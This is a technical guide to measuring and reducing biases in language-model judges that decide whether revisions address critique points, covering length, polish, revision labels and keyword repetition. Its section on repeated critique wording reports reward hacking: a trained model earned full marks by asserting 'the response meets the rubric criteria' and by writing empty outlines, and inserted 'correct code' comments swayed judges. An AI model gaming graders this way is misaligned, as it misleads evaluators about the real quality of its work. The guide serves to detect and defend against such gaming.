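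Measuring agreement between two models is a useful and inexpensive way to find unclear instructions. But two models from one company may share training data and tendencies, so they can give the same wrong verdict. High agreement between them is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge, though low agreement is still a bad sign. Revisions labeled as addressing none of the feedback had a low pass rate, which gives the labels some outside support. This supports the distinction between "none" and the other two labels more than it supports any single verdict.

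### A validation procedure

A check that avoids these problems takes two raters a few days for most projects:

1. Set aside the test set before writing the prompt. Divide the material by document, so that points about the same text never end up in both the development set and the test set. The 222 items in the ICLR study came from only 63 reviews, and points from the same review tend to be easy or hard together.
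2. Use critiques of the kind the judge will handle later. Planted errors are a good addition because the right answer is known, but they can't replace real feedback.
3. Develop the prompt on the other documents, comparing its verdicts with human ones and adding examples where they differ. Then freeze the prompt and the model version.
4. Have two people rate every test point without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should have the same instructions as the judge, including the rule for partial fixes.
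5. Calculate agreement between the two people, and between the judge and each of them. If the judge agrees with each person about as well as they agree with each other, more work on the prompt is unlikely to help much.
6. Settle the human disagreements and compare the judge with the result. Report the counts in a two-by-two table, along with the share of unaddressed points the judge passed and the share of addressed points it failed.
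7. Break the errors down by type of point and by reviser. A judge that is equally lenient to two models can still rank them correctly, but one that is lenient only to its own relatives can't.
8. Re-examine the disagreements together with an equal number of agreements, in random order, without showing which verdict came from the judge.

The test set needs enough unaddressed points to estimate how often the judge wrongly passes them. If it has 20 and the judge wrongly passes 2, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. If it has 90 and the judge wrongly passes 9, the range narrows to about 5% to 18%. When revisers address 93% of points, a random sample would need almost 1,300 points to include 90 unaddressed ones.

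It takes less work to run the judge first and then randomly draw, say, 100 of its yeses and 100 of its noes for people to rate. The raters shouldn't know which group a point came from or that the groups are equal in size. The evaluator has to weight each group by how common it is in the full set before calculating overall accuracy or the shares in step 6.

The model judge may do well on some kinds of points and poorly on others, in which case the evaluator can split the work. For the recall notice, a model could judge the date, the batch numbers and the length of the apology, and a person could judge whether the directions for finding the batch number would make sense to someone holding the kettle. A new version of the judge needs a new check, even if the prompt stays the same.

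## Bias toward longer, polished or visibly changed revisions

The judge in the ICLR study counted as incorporated 14% of the feedback items that reviewers had not incorporated. These errors do limited harm if they are random, because every reviser then has the same chance of undeserved credit. But if most of them occur on long revisions, a model can raise its score by padding its answers.

A judge is biased toward an irrelevant feature of a revision if, among points with the same true status, it marks more as addressed when the revision has that feature. The feature could be length, tidy formatting or the amount of visibly changed text. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the point. Length is irrelevant to whether the recall notice gives the date, but it matters if the critic asked for a shorter notice.

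In an invented example, people have established that 200 points are unaddressed, 100 in long revisions and 100 in short ones. The judge wrongly passes 18 of the points in long revisions and 6 of those in short ones. Its length bias is the difference between these error rates, 12 percentage points. A judge that wrongly passed 18 points in each group would make more mistakes but have no length bias.

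A gap of that size can change a ranking. Suppose two models each address half of their points, one in long revisions and the other in short ones, and the judge recognizes 95% of the real repairs by either model. The measured addressed rate will be 56.5% for the model with long revisions and 50.5% for the model with short ones.

The evaluator also has to measure the gap for addressed points, because it can be in the opposite direction. Padding may make an unaddressed point look addressed, but it may also make the judge overlook a real repair.

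### Why a correlation with length proves nothing

Many critiques ask for additions, so revisions that address them should be longer. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a judge favors length just because it passes more points in longer revisions. In the ICLR study, reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving AI feedback added about 80 words on average, while the reviews of those who ignored it grew by about 2. Most of the feedback had asked for more specific comments, which usually take more words.

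A judge with no length bias would still produce a strong correlation between length and pass rate if longer revisions addressed more of the critique's points. Suppose the judge passes 95% of addressed points and 10% of unaddressed ones, whatever the length. If long revisions address 80% of the points and short ones address 50%, the judge will pass 78% of the points for long revisions and about 53% for short ones.

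People may favor length too, so comparing the judge with them doesn't always show whether it has this bias. Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare 100 original reviews with their updated versions, without saying which was which, and the researchers preferred the updated version 89% of the time. The reviewers had adopted most of the feedback on these reviews, so the preference was probably deserved. But the same paper cites earlier work in which people who evaluated peer reviews were highly susceptible to length bias. If the human reference verdicts favor long revisions, a judge with the same bias will agree with them and look accurate.

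### When the judge picks the answer that is still wrong

The most striking evidence that a judge can overlook a repair comes from a pairwise experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. They started with answers by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, for a total of 2,000. Gemini 3 Flash and a weaker model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, each revised every flawed answer with and without feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the conversation and the two revisions in random order, without seeing the feedback, and picked the better revision or declared a tie.

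The researchers also checked that this judge could tell a sound answer from a flawed one. It preferred the original to the corrupted version in 96.6% of cases when the error swapped cause and effect, and in 98.7% to 99.4% for the other three kinds of error.

It did much worse with revisions:

| Pairs | Reviser | Chose version with feedback | Chose version without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
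| All planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| Planted errors that only the version with feedback fixed | Gemini 3 Flash (205 pairs) | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors that only the version with feedback fixed | Qwen3-8B (574 pairs) | 80.9% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints that only the version with feedback addressed | Gemini 3 Flash (215 pairs) | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints that only the version with feedback addressed | Qwen3-8B (274 pairs) | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

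In the top row, the judge preferred the versions written without feedback, even though feedback had raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because both versions had fixed the error in most of these pairs, so the judge could choose between them on other grounds.

The judge's mistakes are harder to excuse when only one version had fixed the error. With Gemini 3 Flash as the reviser, the judge preferred the version that was still wrong in 39% of these pairs and called another 6% a tie. On real conversations, it chose the version that had not addressed the complaint almost twice as often as the one that had.

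However, a model also decided which revisions counted as fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them one at a time and could see the explicit feedback, so some of the 205 pairs were probably included by mistake. It judged that both of Gemini 3 Flash's versions had fixed the error in about 1,700 cases. If it wrongly failed 3% of the versions written without feedback, about 51 of the 205 pairs would really contain two good answers, and a judge comparing them could reasonably have chosen either. The same error rate would account for only about 30 of Qwen3-8B's 574 pairs, so part of the difference between 54.6% and 80.9% may come from mislabeled pairs.

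Mislabeling at that rate can't explain the whole result. Even if the judge had not chosen the version with feedback in any of the 51 mislabeled cases, it would have been right in only 73% of the other 154. The figures for real conversations are much weaker evidence, because the verdicts on what counted as addressed matched human verdicts with a kappa of only 0.24. Nobody checked the pairwise choices against human judgments.

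### Polish, or errors the judge can't see

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge gives more weight to polish than to substance. They had a model classify the main improvement in each revision as content (facts, completeness or logic) or style (tone, conciseness or formatting). Content was the main improvement more often in revisions made with feedback. Without feedback to identify the problems, the reviser made more style changes.

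A follow-up experiment compared answers that had each been revised twice. The researchers took the answers that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix without feedback and had it revise them again, either with the feedback or without it. The judge preferred the answer revised twice without feedback in 57.3% of pairs, and the one that had received feedback in the second round in 28.9%. In the 123 pairs where only the answer revised with feedback was fixed, the judge chose that answer 34.2% of the time.

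That fits a bias toward polish but doesn't establish one, because the researchers never changed the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. A reviser that concentrates on one complaint may also leave other weaknesses unfixed, and a judge could reasonably penalize those, even if they shouldn't outweigh a plain error.

The paper also offers a rival explanation: judges miss errors they could not have fixed themselves. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's pairs. It chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the same error without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback. When Qwen3-8B judged its own pairs, it was right 67.6% of the time, about 13 percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller trial with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the reviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed answer in 95.2%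 of cases, perhaps because the errors this reviser struggled with were easy for the judge to see.

The judge could probably notice most of the errors, though some may be hard both to fix and to notice. When it compared original and corrupted answers, it failed to choose the original only about 1.5% of the time, or on about 31 answers if that check covered all 2,000. Even if all 31 were among Gemini 3 Flash's 205 difficult pairs, the judge still chose the sound answer in at least about 85% of those cases when nothing else differed.

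An original and its corrupted copy differ in one place, so comparing them shows where the error is. Two separate revisions of a long answer differ almost everywhere, so comparing them doesn't isolate the error. The most plausible account is that the judge can often recognize an error once something directs it to the right sentence, but otherwise tends to prefer the more polished answer.

### Telling the judge that a text is a revision

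Some prompts also label the text as a revision, give the attempt number, or include the score from the last round.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran an early test of what they call refinement-aware bias. Six judges scored improved answers to 500 questions, first without and then with the refinement history. With the history, average scores rose for four judges and fell for two, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the judge consistently scored refined answers higher. The largest change was a fall from 5.23 to 4.94, for ChatGPT, and the largest rise was 0.17, for Claude 3.5. The paper's headline measure doesn't show this disagreement because it uses the absolute size of each change. All six judges are now obsolete, so the test is mainly useful as a design to copy.

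A larger experiment found that information about earlier attempts can lower scores substantially. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. One prompt gave no history, another called the text a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random, always below the pass mark of 4, so they contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the full history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 and 14 percentage points.

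The presence of an earlier score mattered more than its size. In a test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the word "revision" and 4.36 with the full history. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. Effects also varied by task and were weakest for code review.

The test most relevant to verdicts on critique points used labels instead of scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified and asked GPT-4.1 to classify them again. It corrected 21.6% with no history, 23.0% when the prompt called the item a revision, and only 11.3% when the prompt included the old, wrong label. By analogy, a judge that reads "attempt 1: not addressed" may be less likely to recognize a repair in attempt 2, which would penalize models that fix a point late.

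Labels that suggest a text is newer can have the opposite effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges compared pairs of answers, one labeled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950. Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose a given answer by 30 points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing. For Gemini, the changes were 16 and 4 points. A 75-year gap is a much stronger cue than "draft 2", and an answer from 1950 might well be out of date, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a version label.

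*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) is a closer match in design, giving judges identical documents under different filenames, including one ending in "_v2". For one of its three judges, only 19% of the bias linked to labels was persistent, compared with 57% and 62% for the other two. Subtracting a fixed amount from every relabeled text won't remove a bias that mostly depends on the document.

### How much length matters now

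Recent measurements of length bias disagree, and the differences come partly from what the extra words contain.

Some experiments find almost no bias toward longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it covers on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions. It warns against generalizing, because it used one prompt and one way of measuring length. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), by contrast, making the better answer wordier biased all five of the 2026 language-model judges. The order of the answers, once the best-known source of bias, affected none of them.

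*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates padding from useful length. When one answer was a padded copy of the other, three judges preferred the padded version, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer was missing important content, all of them chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. A single "length bias" score would not distinguish a preference for filler from a preference for complete answers.

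Judges also seem to do better when they have something definite to check. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored answers one at a time from 1 to 10, using criteria that emphasized correctness and relevance. Padding lowered GPT-4o's average slightly, from 9.12 to 8.78, while a factual error cut it to 4.00. The criteria may explain why padding didn't raise scores, but the study didn't run the same test with criteria that rewarded thoroughness.

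Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used 500 math problems with pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge that favors length. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 94.0% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.0%, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 76.4%. To test for formatting bias, they added equations and step headings to wrong answers and reduced right answers to plain text. The three judges chose correctly 97.6%, 95.2% and 91.2% of the time, in the same order. These figures reflect ordinary mistakes as well as bias, since a judge can also choose a wrong answer because it didn't check the arithmetic.

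In all of these experiments, the judges decided which answer was better or how good an answer was, not whether a revision addressed a critique point. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's reported length bias applies to this task, but the results do justify testing for it, especially with smaller judges.

### A visible change that fixes nothing

The strength coach in the study by Yen and colleagues shows how visible change can mislead. A line-by-line comparison would mark each reworded refusal as new text in the place the critic had complained about, even though the refusal still cited the netball team instead of the user's gender.

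This case is harder than GPT-5.2's advice on painting, where the changes had nothing to do with the feedback. If a judge is asked whether the coach "revised the refusal in response to the feedback", it could easily say yes. If it is asked whether the refusal names the user's gender as the reason, it would have to find those words to say yes, and the refusal doesn't contain them.

Models differ in how often they change their work when revising. In the coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its previous program unchanged in 48% of its revised attempts and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Tests decided success in those tasks, so a judge's bias could not affect the scores. If the same habits carried over to essays or reports, a judge biased toward visible change would favor the models that always rewrite something, because an unchanged text contains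 no edits to mistake for repairs.

The revision studies don't measure this bias directly. Yen and colleagues' annotators were models that worked with a marked comparison of the two versions, so their labels could contain the bias.

### Building matched test pairs

A matched test pair consists of two revisions that respond to the same point and have the same correct verdict but differ in one feature. This avoids the problem that long revisions tend to answer different critiques from short ones.

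The easiest way to make a pair is to take a revision whose status people have already settled and alter something that doesn't bear on the point. Four pairs for the recall notice might look like this:

| Feature | Question | One version | The other version | Correct verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Does the notice say where on the kettle to find the batch number? | Lists the batch numbers only | Adds 80 words on the company's safety record | No |
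| Formatting | Does the notice say where on the kettle to find the batch number? | Plain paragraphs | The same words under headings, with bullets | No |
| Visible change | Is the apology one sentence long? | Keeps three of the draft's five sentences as they were | Rewords all three | No |
| Length | Does the notice give the recall date? | Gives the date | Gives the date and adds the same 80 words | Yes |

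The last pair tests whether the judge still finds real repairs in long texts. Including a few revisions that are longer because they do what the critic asked also helps, since a judge that fails on those has become biased against length. *Judging the Judges* used shortened answers for a similar check.

A language model can write the altered versions, but people have to check them, because the padding might mention "the label under the base" and so answer the question by accident. Ye and colleagues required an altered answer to keep its meaning and correctness but differ enough from the original to be a useful test. Yin and colleagues read 50 of the altered examples for each new bias they tested, to confirm that the facts were unchanged and the text sounded natural.

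The judge should see the two versions in separate calls, since in practice it will never see them side by side. It should also judge some identical texts twice, because random changes in its verdicts could otherwise be mistaken for bias. Ye and colleagues used such repeats to measure how often a judge's verdict changes at random. GPT-4o gave a different verdict on 0.2% of repeated comparisons and on 2.3% of those with a lengthened answer. For Qwen2, the figures were 0.6% and 11.6%.

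What matters afterwards is how many pairs flip in each direction. The 18 and 6 passes in the invented example could come from 100 matched pairs, with these results:

| Judge's verdicts on an unaddressed point | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Passes both versions | 5 |
| Passes only the long version | 13 |
| Passes only the short version | 1 |
| Fails both versions | 81 |

The bias is (13 − 1) / 100, or 12 percentage points, as before. If length had no effect, each of the 14 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would happen about once in 550 tries. Matching also narrows the plausible range for the bias to roughly 5 to 19 points, compared with 3 to 21 if the long and short revisions had been unrelated.

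The judge's errors on the five pairs it passed in both versions are unrelated to length, so removing the length bias would not fix them.

### Which remedies are worth using

Hiding version labels, attempt numbers and earlier verdicts is the obvious first step, because it is easy and the judge rarely needs them. It works better than telling the judge to ignore them, a warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tried on GPT-4.1. On 219 marketing messages that an older model had classified correctly, adding a wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% without the warning, but left it unchanged at 74.4% with the warning. On messages the older model had misclassified, showing its label lowered the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5% even with the warning. In a test on one summary, showing the earlier score lowered the result by 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it.

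Hiding labels doesn't reduce the bias toward length, and it doesn't hide changes from a judge that also sees the draft. When the question doesn't require a comparison, the evaluator can leave out the draft and show the judge only the revised notice. The judge then can't favor sentences for being reworded, because it can't identify them.

A standard precaution against position bias in pairwise comparisons is to judge the two answers twice, swapping their order. Recent judges may no longer have this bias, and in *Judging the Judges* swapping lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three judges on deliberately misleading pairs.

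Asking one question per point is the most promising remedy, although the evidence is indirect. In the planted-error study, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed well with people about whether a revision had fixed an error when the prompt described that error, but it often chose the wrong answer when asked which was better overall. A specific question directs the judge to the relevant passage and makes the polish of everything else irrelevant. No study has yet given a judge matched pairs under both kinds of prompt, which would show how much of the bias the specific question removes.

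A specific question works better when the judge must support its answer with a quotation. For the reworded refusal, the judge would have to quote the words that name the user's gender, and the closest it could find is a sentence about netball. A general request for reasons is less useful. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), most judges favored answers labeled as recent but rarely mentioned the date in their explanations, so a sensible explanation doesn't show that the label had no effect. Step-by-step reasoning has a mixed record. It was the best single strategy for three judges on the misleading pairs in *Judging the Judges*, but in the test on one summary it increased the effect of an earlier score from 0.43 to 0.63.

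In experiments by Yin and colleagues, warning the judge about length changed its accuracy on the length test by only about one point, up or down. A second pass, in which the judge reviewed its first verdict for length bias and then decided again, raised Gemma 4's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 94.0% to 98.6%. Claude gained less than one point when the second prompt mentioned only bias in general, but almost four points when it defined seven biases without saying which one applied. An evaluator who doesn't know which bias is at work can therefore list the likely ones. The extra pass is worthwhile with a weak judge, but switching to a stronger one may be simpler.

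A statistical correction for length that subtracts credit for every added word will penalize a writer who added 80 words because the critique asked for detail. Limiting the length of revisions has a similar drawback when the critique asks for additions. It is safer to use human-rated points to estimate how often the judge wrongly passes unaddressed points, separately for long and short revisions. If the two rates differ, people can rate more of the long revisions.

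After adopting any of these remedies, the evaluator should rerun all the matched pairs with the new prompt, including those with addressed points. A stricter prompt may stop the judge from passing the padded notice that omits the directions, but it may also make the judge wrongly fail the padded notice that gives the date.

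## Bias toward revisions that repeat the critique's wording

A critic asks the writer of a recall notice to cut the apology to one sentence. The revised apology begins "in one sentence, we apologise" but runs to three sentences. If a judge takes the repeated phrase as a sign of compliance, it will answer yes without counting the sentences.

Judges may be tempted to check only whether a revision repeats the critique's words, because this usually gives the right answer. A writer who follows a request for the recall date, for example, will probably write "recall date" somewhere. The shortcut becomes a bias, like length bias, when a judge passes more points in revisions that repeat the critique's words than in revisions of the same quality that don't.

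### When repetition is a fault and when it is the fix

The apology repeats the critique's words instead of fixing the problem. A notice that says "the recall date is 3 March" also repeats them, but this does no harm because the notice fixes the problem too. When the critic supplies the text, repeating it is the fix. For example, if the critic asks the writer to add "Stop using the kettle now", the writer should copy those words exactly.

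In one real case, an ICLR reviewer kept a complaint about visual tasks and pasted in the questions that the feedback had suggested. Thakkar and colleagues count this feedback as incorporated, although their rule is not to pass a revision that keeps the original comment verbatim.

That rule is presumably there to catch reviewers who changed nothing. It works when the feedback asks the reviewer to reword a comment, because the old wording should then disappear. But if the feedback asks for an addition, the reviewer can reasonably leave the old comment alone, so the rule fails.

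The opposite rule, counting feedback as incorporated whenever its words appear in the revision, would judge the pasted questions correctly but fail in other cases. Another ICLR reviewer had called an assumption behind three theorems strong, and the feedback asked why it was a problem. The reviewer responded by citing two earlier papers that go beyond the assumption and asking the authors to discuss the harder setting. This does what the feedback asked but uses hardly any of its wording apart from technical terms.

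Rules that count words are also easy to satisfy without doing anything useful. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a request for a short company description that uses "innovation" at least three times. A text that repeats the word three times in a row, then describes the company's collapse, passes a keyword count. Evaluators can use word overlap with the critique to choose which revisions a person should read, but they shouldn't base the verdict on it.

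### Evidence from other grading tasks

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated this bias in revisions. The experiments below concern search results, code and first answers to questions, so applying their findings to revisions is an inference.

The simplest experiment, in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025), inserted search queries into passages of 100 random words. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant" to the query. The full query fooled it more often than the same words scattered through the passage. GPT-4o, a slightly newer model, was far more resistant.

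A more recent result suggests that keywords alone no longer have much effect, at least on a well-designed system. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system built on GPT-5 models that scores students' short answers about difficult situations from 1 to 5. They added a sentence to each of 545 answers. The average score was 3.11 without an added sentence, 3.09 with one naming the skill being assessed ("This question is designed to assess collaboration"), and 3.12 with one restating the scenario. But a stock promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" raised it to 3.28.

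Unlike the other additions, the promise is a claim to do what the graders want. Part of the increase may be deserved, since the sentence describes how the student would behave. But other experiments also suggest that judges are more vulnerable to claims of compliance than to keywords alone.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) inserted the comment "correct code" into programs without changing what they did. The share of wrong C++ programs accepted as correct rose from 41.6% to 51.0% for GPT-4o and from 20.7% to 36.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old, but the design is close to a matched test pair because the two versions of each program differ only in the claim of correctness.

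Models can learn to make such claims if a judge rewards them. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models on science questions. The reward came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which judged the answers against a list of criteria. In one run, the model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the criteria. After 600 steps of training on the judge's verdicts, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the criteria or stating that the answer was good.

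One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The model described the derivation instead of giving it, wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. A model trained by a different method supplied formulas and scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text. The average score for the run fell from 0.830 to 0.404, though some of that fall may reflect the stricter prompt. The other model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is a weak control. The judge regraded only the 1.7% of that model's answers that the search had flagged, so the average could not have fallen by more than about 0.02.

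In a separate run, the model came even closer to repeating a critique. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote an outline with instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications". The outline explained nothing, but the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. When the judge regraded answers of this kind, the run's average fell from 0.677 to 0.362. The model had learned this habit without seeing the criteria while it answered, and copying is much easier for a reviser, which has the critique in its prompt.

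### Shared words or a shared topic

Judges may also give credit for text just because it is about the right subject. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

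To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers judged correct and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had originally marked as met, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Both models therefore still credited most of the criteria after the required content was removed. But the experiment didn't control whether the remaining statements repeated the criterion's words, so it doesn't show whether the models gave credit for shared wording or for a shared topic.

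Topic matching is a common cause of wrongly awarded credit, though not the main one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines 53,447 cases in which a judge used for training gave credit that three stronger judges unanimously refused. A model sorted the cases by cause. In 21.1% of them, the judge had checked only the broad topic instead of the precise claim, and in 32.9% it had given credit for meeting one part of a request that had several. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same, so a stronger judge should reduce the problem without removing it.

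A judge can also make the opposite error and reject a real repair because the expected words are missing. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that explained GitHub's filters for code matching public sources. Claude Opus 4.7 marked a criterion as violated because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure, although the criterion was met according to the reference label. This single example shows that the error happens, but not how often.

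The closest evidence from actual revisions is mildly reassuring. Some of the planted errors used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues reverse the meaning of a sentence while keeping its words. For example, a sentence saying that inflation forces a central bank to raise interest rates is changed to say that the rate rise forces inflation. A judge that only matched words couldn't tell the repaired sentence from the broken one, yet the study's judge agreed well with people on planted errors. However, the agreement figure covers four kinds of error together, and the researchers didn't create revisions that repeated the feedback without acting on it.

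### A test with four versions

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human verdicts can miss this bias if few revisions in the sample repeat the critique without fixing the problem. In the search experiment, Alaofi and colleagues found that labels produced with the basic prompt agreed well with human labels but were especially easy to skew with keywords.

A direct test needs four versions of one revision, with and without the fix, and with and without the critique's words. For the apology, they could be:

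| | Repeats the critic's words | Uses other words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | In one sentence, we apologise for this fault. | With sincere regret, we apologise for this fault. |
| Not fixed | In one sentence, we apologise for this fault. We know it is worrying. We are sorry for the trouble. | With sincere regret, we apologise for this fault. We know it is worrying. We are sorry for the trouble. |

"In one sentence" and "With sincere regret" each have three words, so length can't explain a difference between the columns. As with other matched pairs, the judge sees each version in a separate call. Its four verdicts form a pattern:

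| Fixed, critic's words | Fixed, other words | Not fixed, critic's words | Not fixed, other words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The judge checks the fix |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | It accepts the words in place of the fix |
| Yes | No | No | No | It requires both the fix and the words |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | It looks only at the words |
| No | Yes | No | No | It distrusts repeated words |
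| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It isn't checking this point |

Weak judges may often give the same verdict in all four cells. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) varied the fix but not the wording. For each pair, a model wrote two answers to a medical question, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The figure may be low partly because some answers didn't satisfy or violate the criterion as intended.

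One set of four says little, because a judge's verdicts vary from call to call. Suppose an evaluator builds 100 sets from different critique points, and the judge passes this many:

| | Critic's words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 96 | 88 |
| Not fixed | 21 | 7 |

Repeating the critique's wording raises the pass rate by 14 percentage points for unaddressed points and by 8 for addressed ones. A model that addresses half of the critique's points would get a measured rate of 58.5% if it always repeated the critique's wording and 47.5% if it used its own words.

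The test sets should include versions that claim to fix the problem but don't, since such claims seem to mislead judges more than keywords do. In the batch number example, one such version could include the sentence "This notice explains where to find the batch number on the product" and then never explain it. The test should leave out points for which the critic supplied the exact text, because the writer can't fix them in other words.

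### What to do about it

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists writing to match the grading keywords as a known weakness of model judges. It doesn't measure the effect, but it suggests keeping the criteria hidden. Hiding them can't work here, because the reviser has to read the critique and the judge has to know its points.

The evaluator can instead reword the point before judging. "Is the apology one sentence long?" still shares a phrase with the false repair, so a better wording is "How many sentences does the apology contain?" The judge then has to count, and a program can check whether the count is one. In the stent example, Fan and Yoon contrast a criterion that the model "considers" the patient's location with one that it "asks for" the location, which is an action the answer either includes or omits. Because rewording can also change what the critic asked for, Fan and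 Yoon keep a new wording only if it preserves the meaning and brings the judge's verdicts closer to reference verdicts on separate cases.

Asking the judge to quote the passage that addresses the point is more widely applicable, but the judge may quote only the words repeated from the critique. Wang and colleagues used a program to withdraw credit when the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. This lowered the average in the first run only from 0.422 to 0.404, so the new instructions to the judge had already prevented most of the undeserved credit. For the apology, the prompt should require the judge to quote all three sentences.

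Wang and colleagues also wrote a prompt telling a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, not to give credit for copying a criterion's language without supplying the substance, and not to let a boast in one place cancel real evidence elsewhere. The second instruction is worth reusing because it protects writers who repeat the critique's wording and also fix the problem.

An evaluator can check a quotation by deleting it from the revision and running the judge again. If the verdict is still yes, either the revision contains the fix twice or the quoted passage wasn't the reason for the verdict. This takes one extra call for each yes, so it is best used on a sample.

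Where possible, the strongest remedy is to check whether the fix works, because the critique's wording then matters much less. If the notice says where to find the batch number, someone who has read only the notice should be able to point to the right place on the kettle. Fan and Yoon automate a similar check by having a small model answer multiple-choice questions using only the response. They discard any question the model can answer without the response, so a correct answer normally depends on information in the response.

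A judge has to carry out the check rather than only describe it. Moon and colleagues prompted judges to write test cases before grading programs, but the judges remained biased. Running the program on real tests would show whether it is correct for the cases those tests cover.

Some requests are only for specific wording. If the critic asks for a safety warning in an exact legal form, a program should compare the revision's warning with the required text character by character and pass the revision only if they match.

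## Turning verdicts into a reported rate

Once every point has a verdict, computing an addressed rate takes a single division. The hard part is choosing what to divide by. For the ICLR trial, Thakkar and colleagues report four rates of uptake, all from the same model verdicts:

| Rate | Share of what | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 17.7% | All 69,836 feedback items | How likely is a feedback item to be used? |
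| 66.7% | The 18,322 items sent to reviewers who then updated their reviews | Once reviewers start editing, how much of the feedback do they use? |
| 69.3% | Each updating reviewer's own items, averaged over reviewers | How much of the feedback does the average updating reviewer use? |
| 89% | The 5,031 reviewers who updated | How many of them used at least one item? |

The first figure should be 17.5%, because reviewers incorporated 12,222 of the 69,836 feedback items. This rate is the right one for organizers deciding whether to run the system again, since they pay for all the feedback, including what reviewers ignore. The system cost about 50 cents a review, or roughly 90 cents for each item that a reviewer used.

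The 66.7% figure is useful for studying what reviewers do after they decide to edit, but it excludes the 73% of feedback recipients who changed nothing. The 89% figure excludes them too, and a reviewer who used one item out of ten counts as much toward it as one who used all ten. Among everyone who received feedback, 23.6% used at least one item.

None of these rates measures the effect of the feedback. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. So some of the reviewers who used a suggestion would probably have edited their reviews anyway.

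### Averaging over points or over revisions

The 66.7% and 69.3% rates cover the same items and differ only in the averaging method. Averaging over points means dividing the number of addressed points by the total number of points. Averaging over revisions means calculating a rate for each revision, then taking the mean of those rates.

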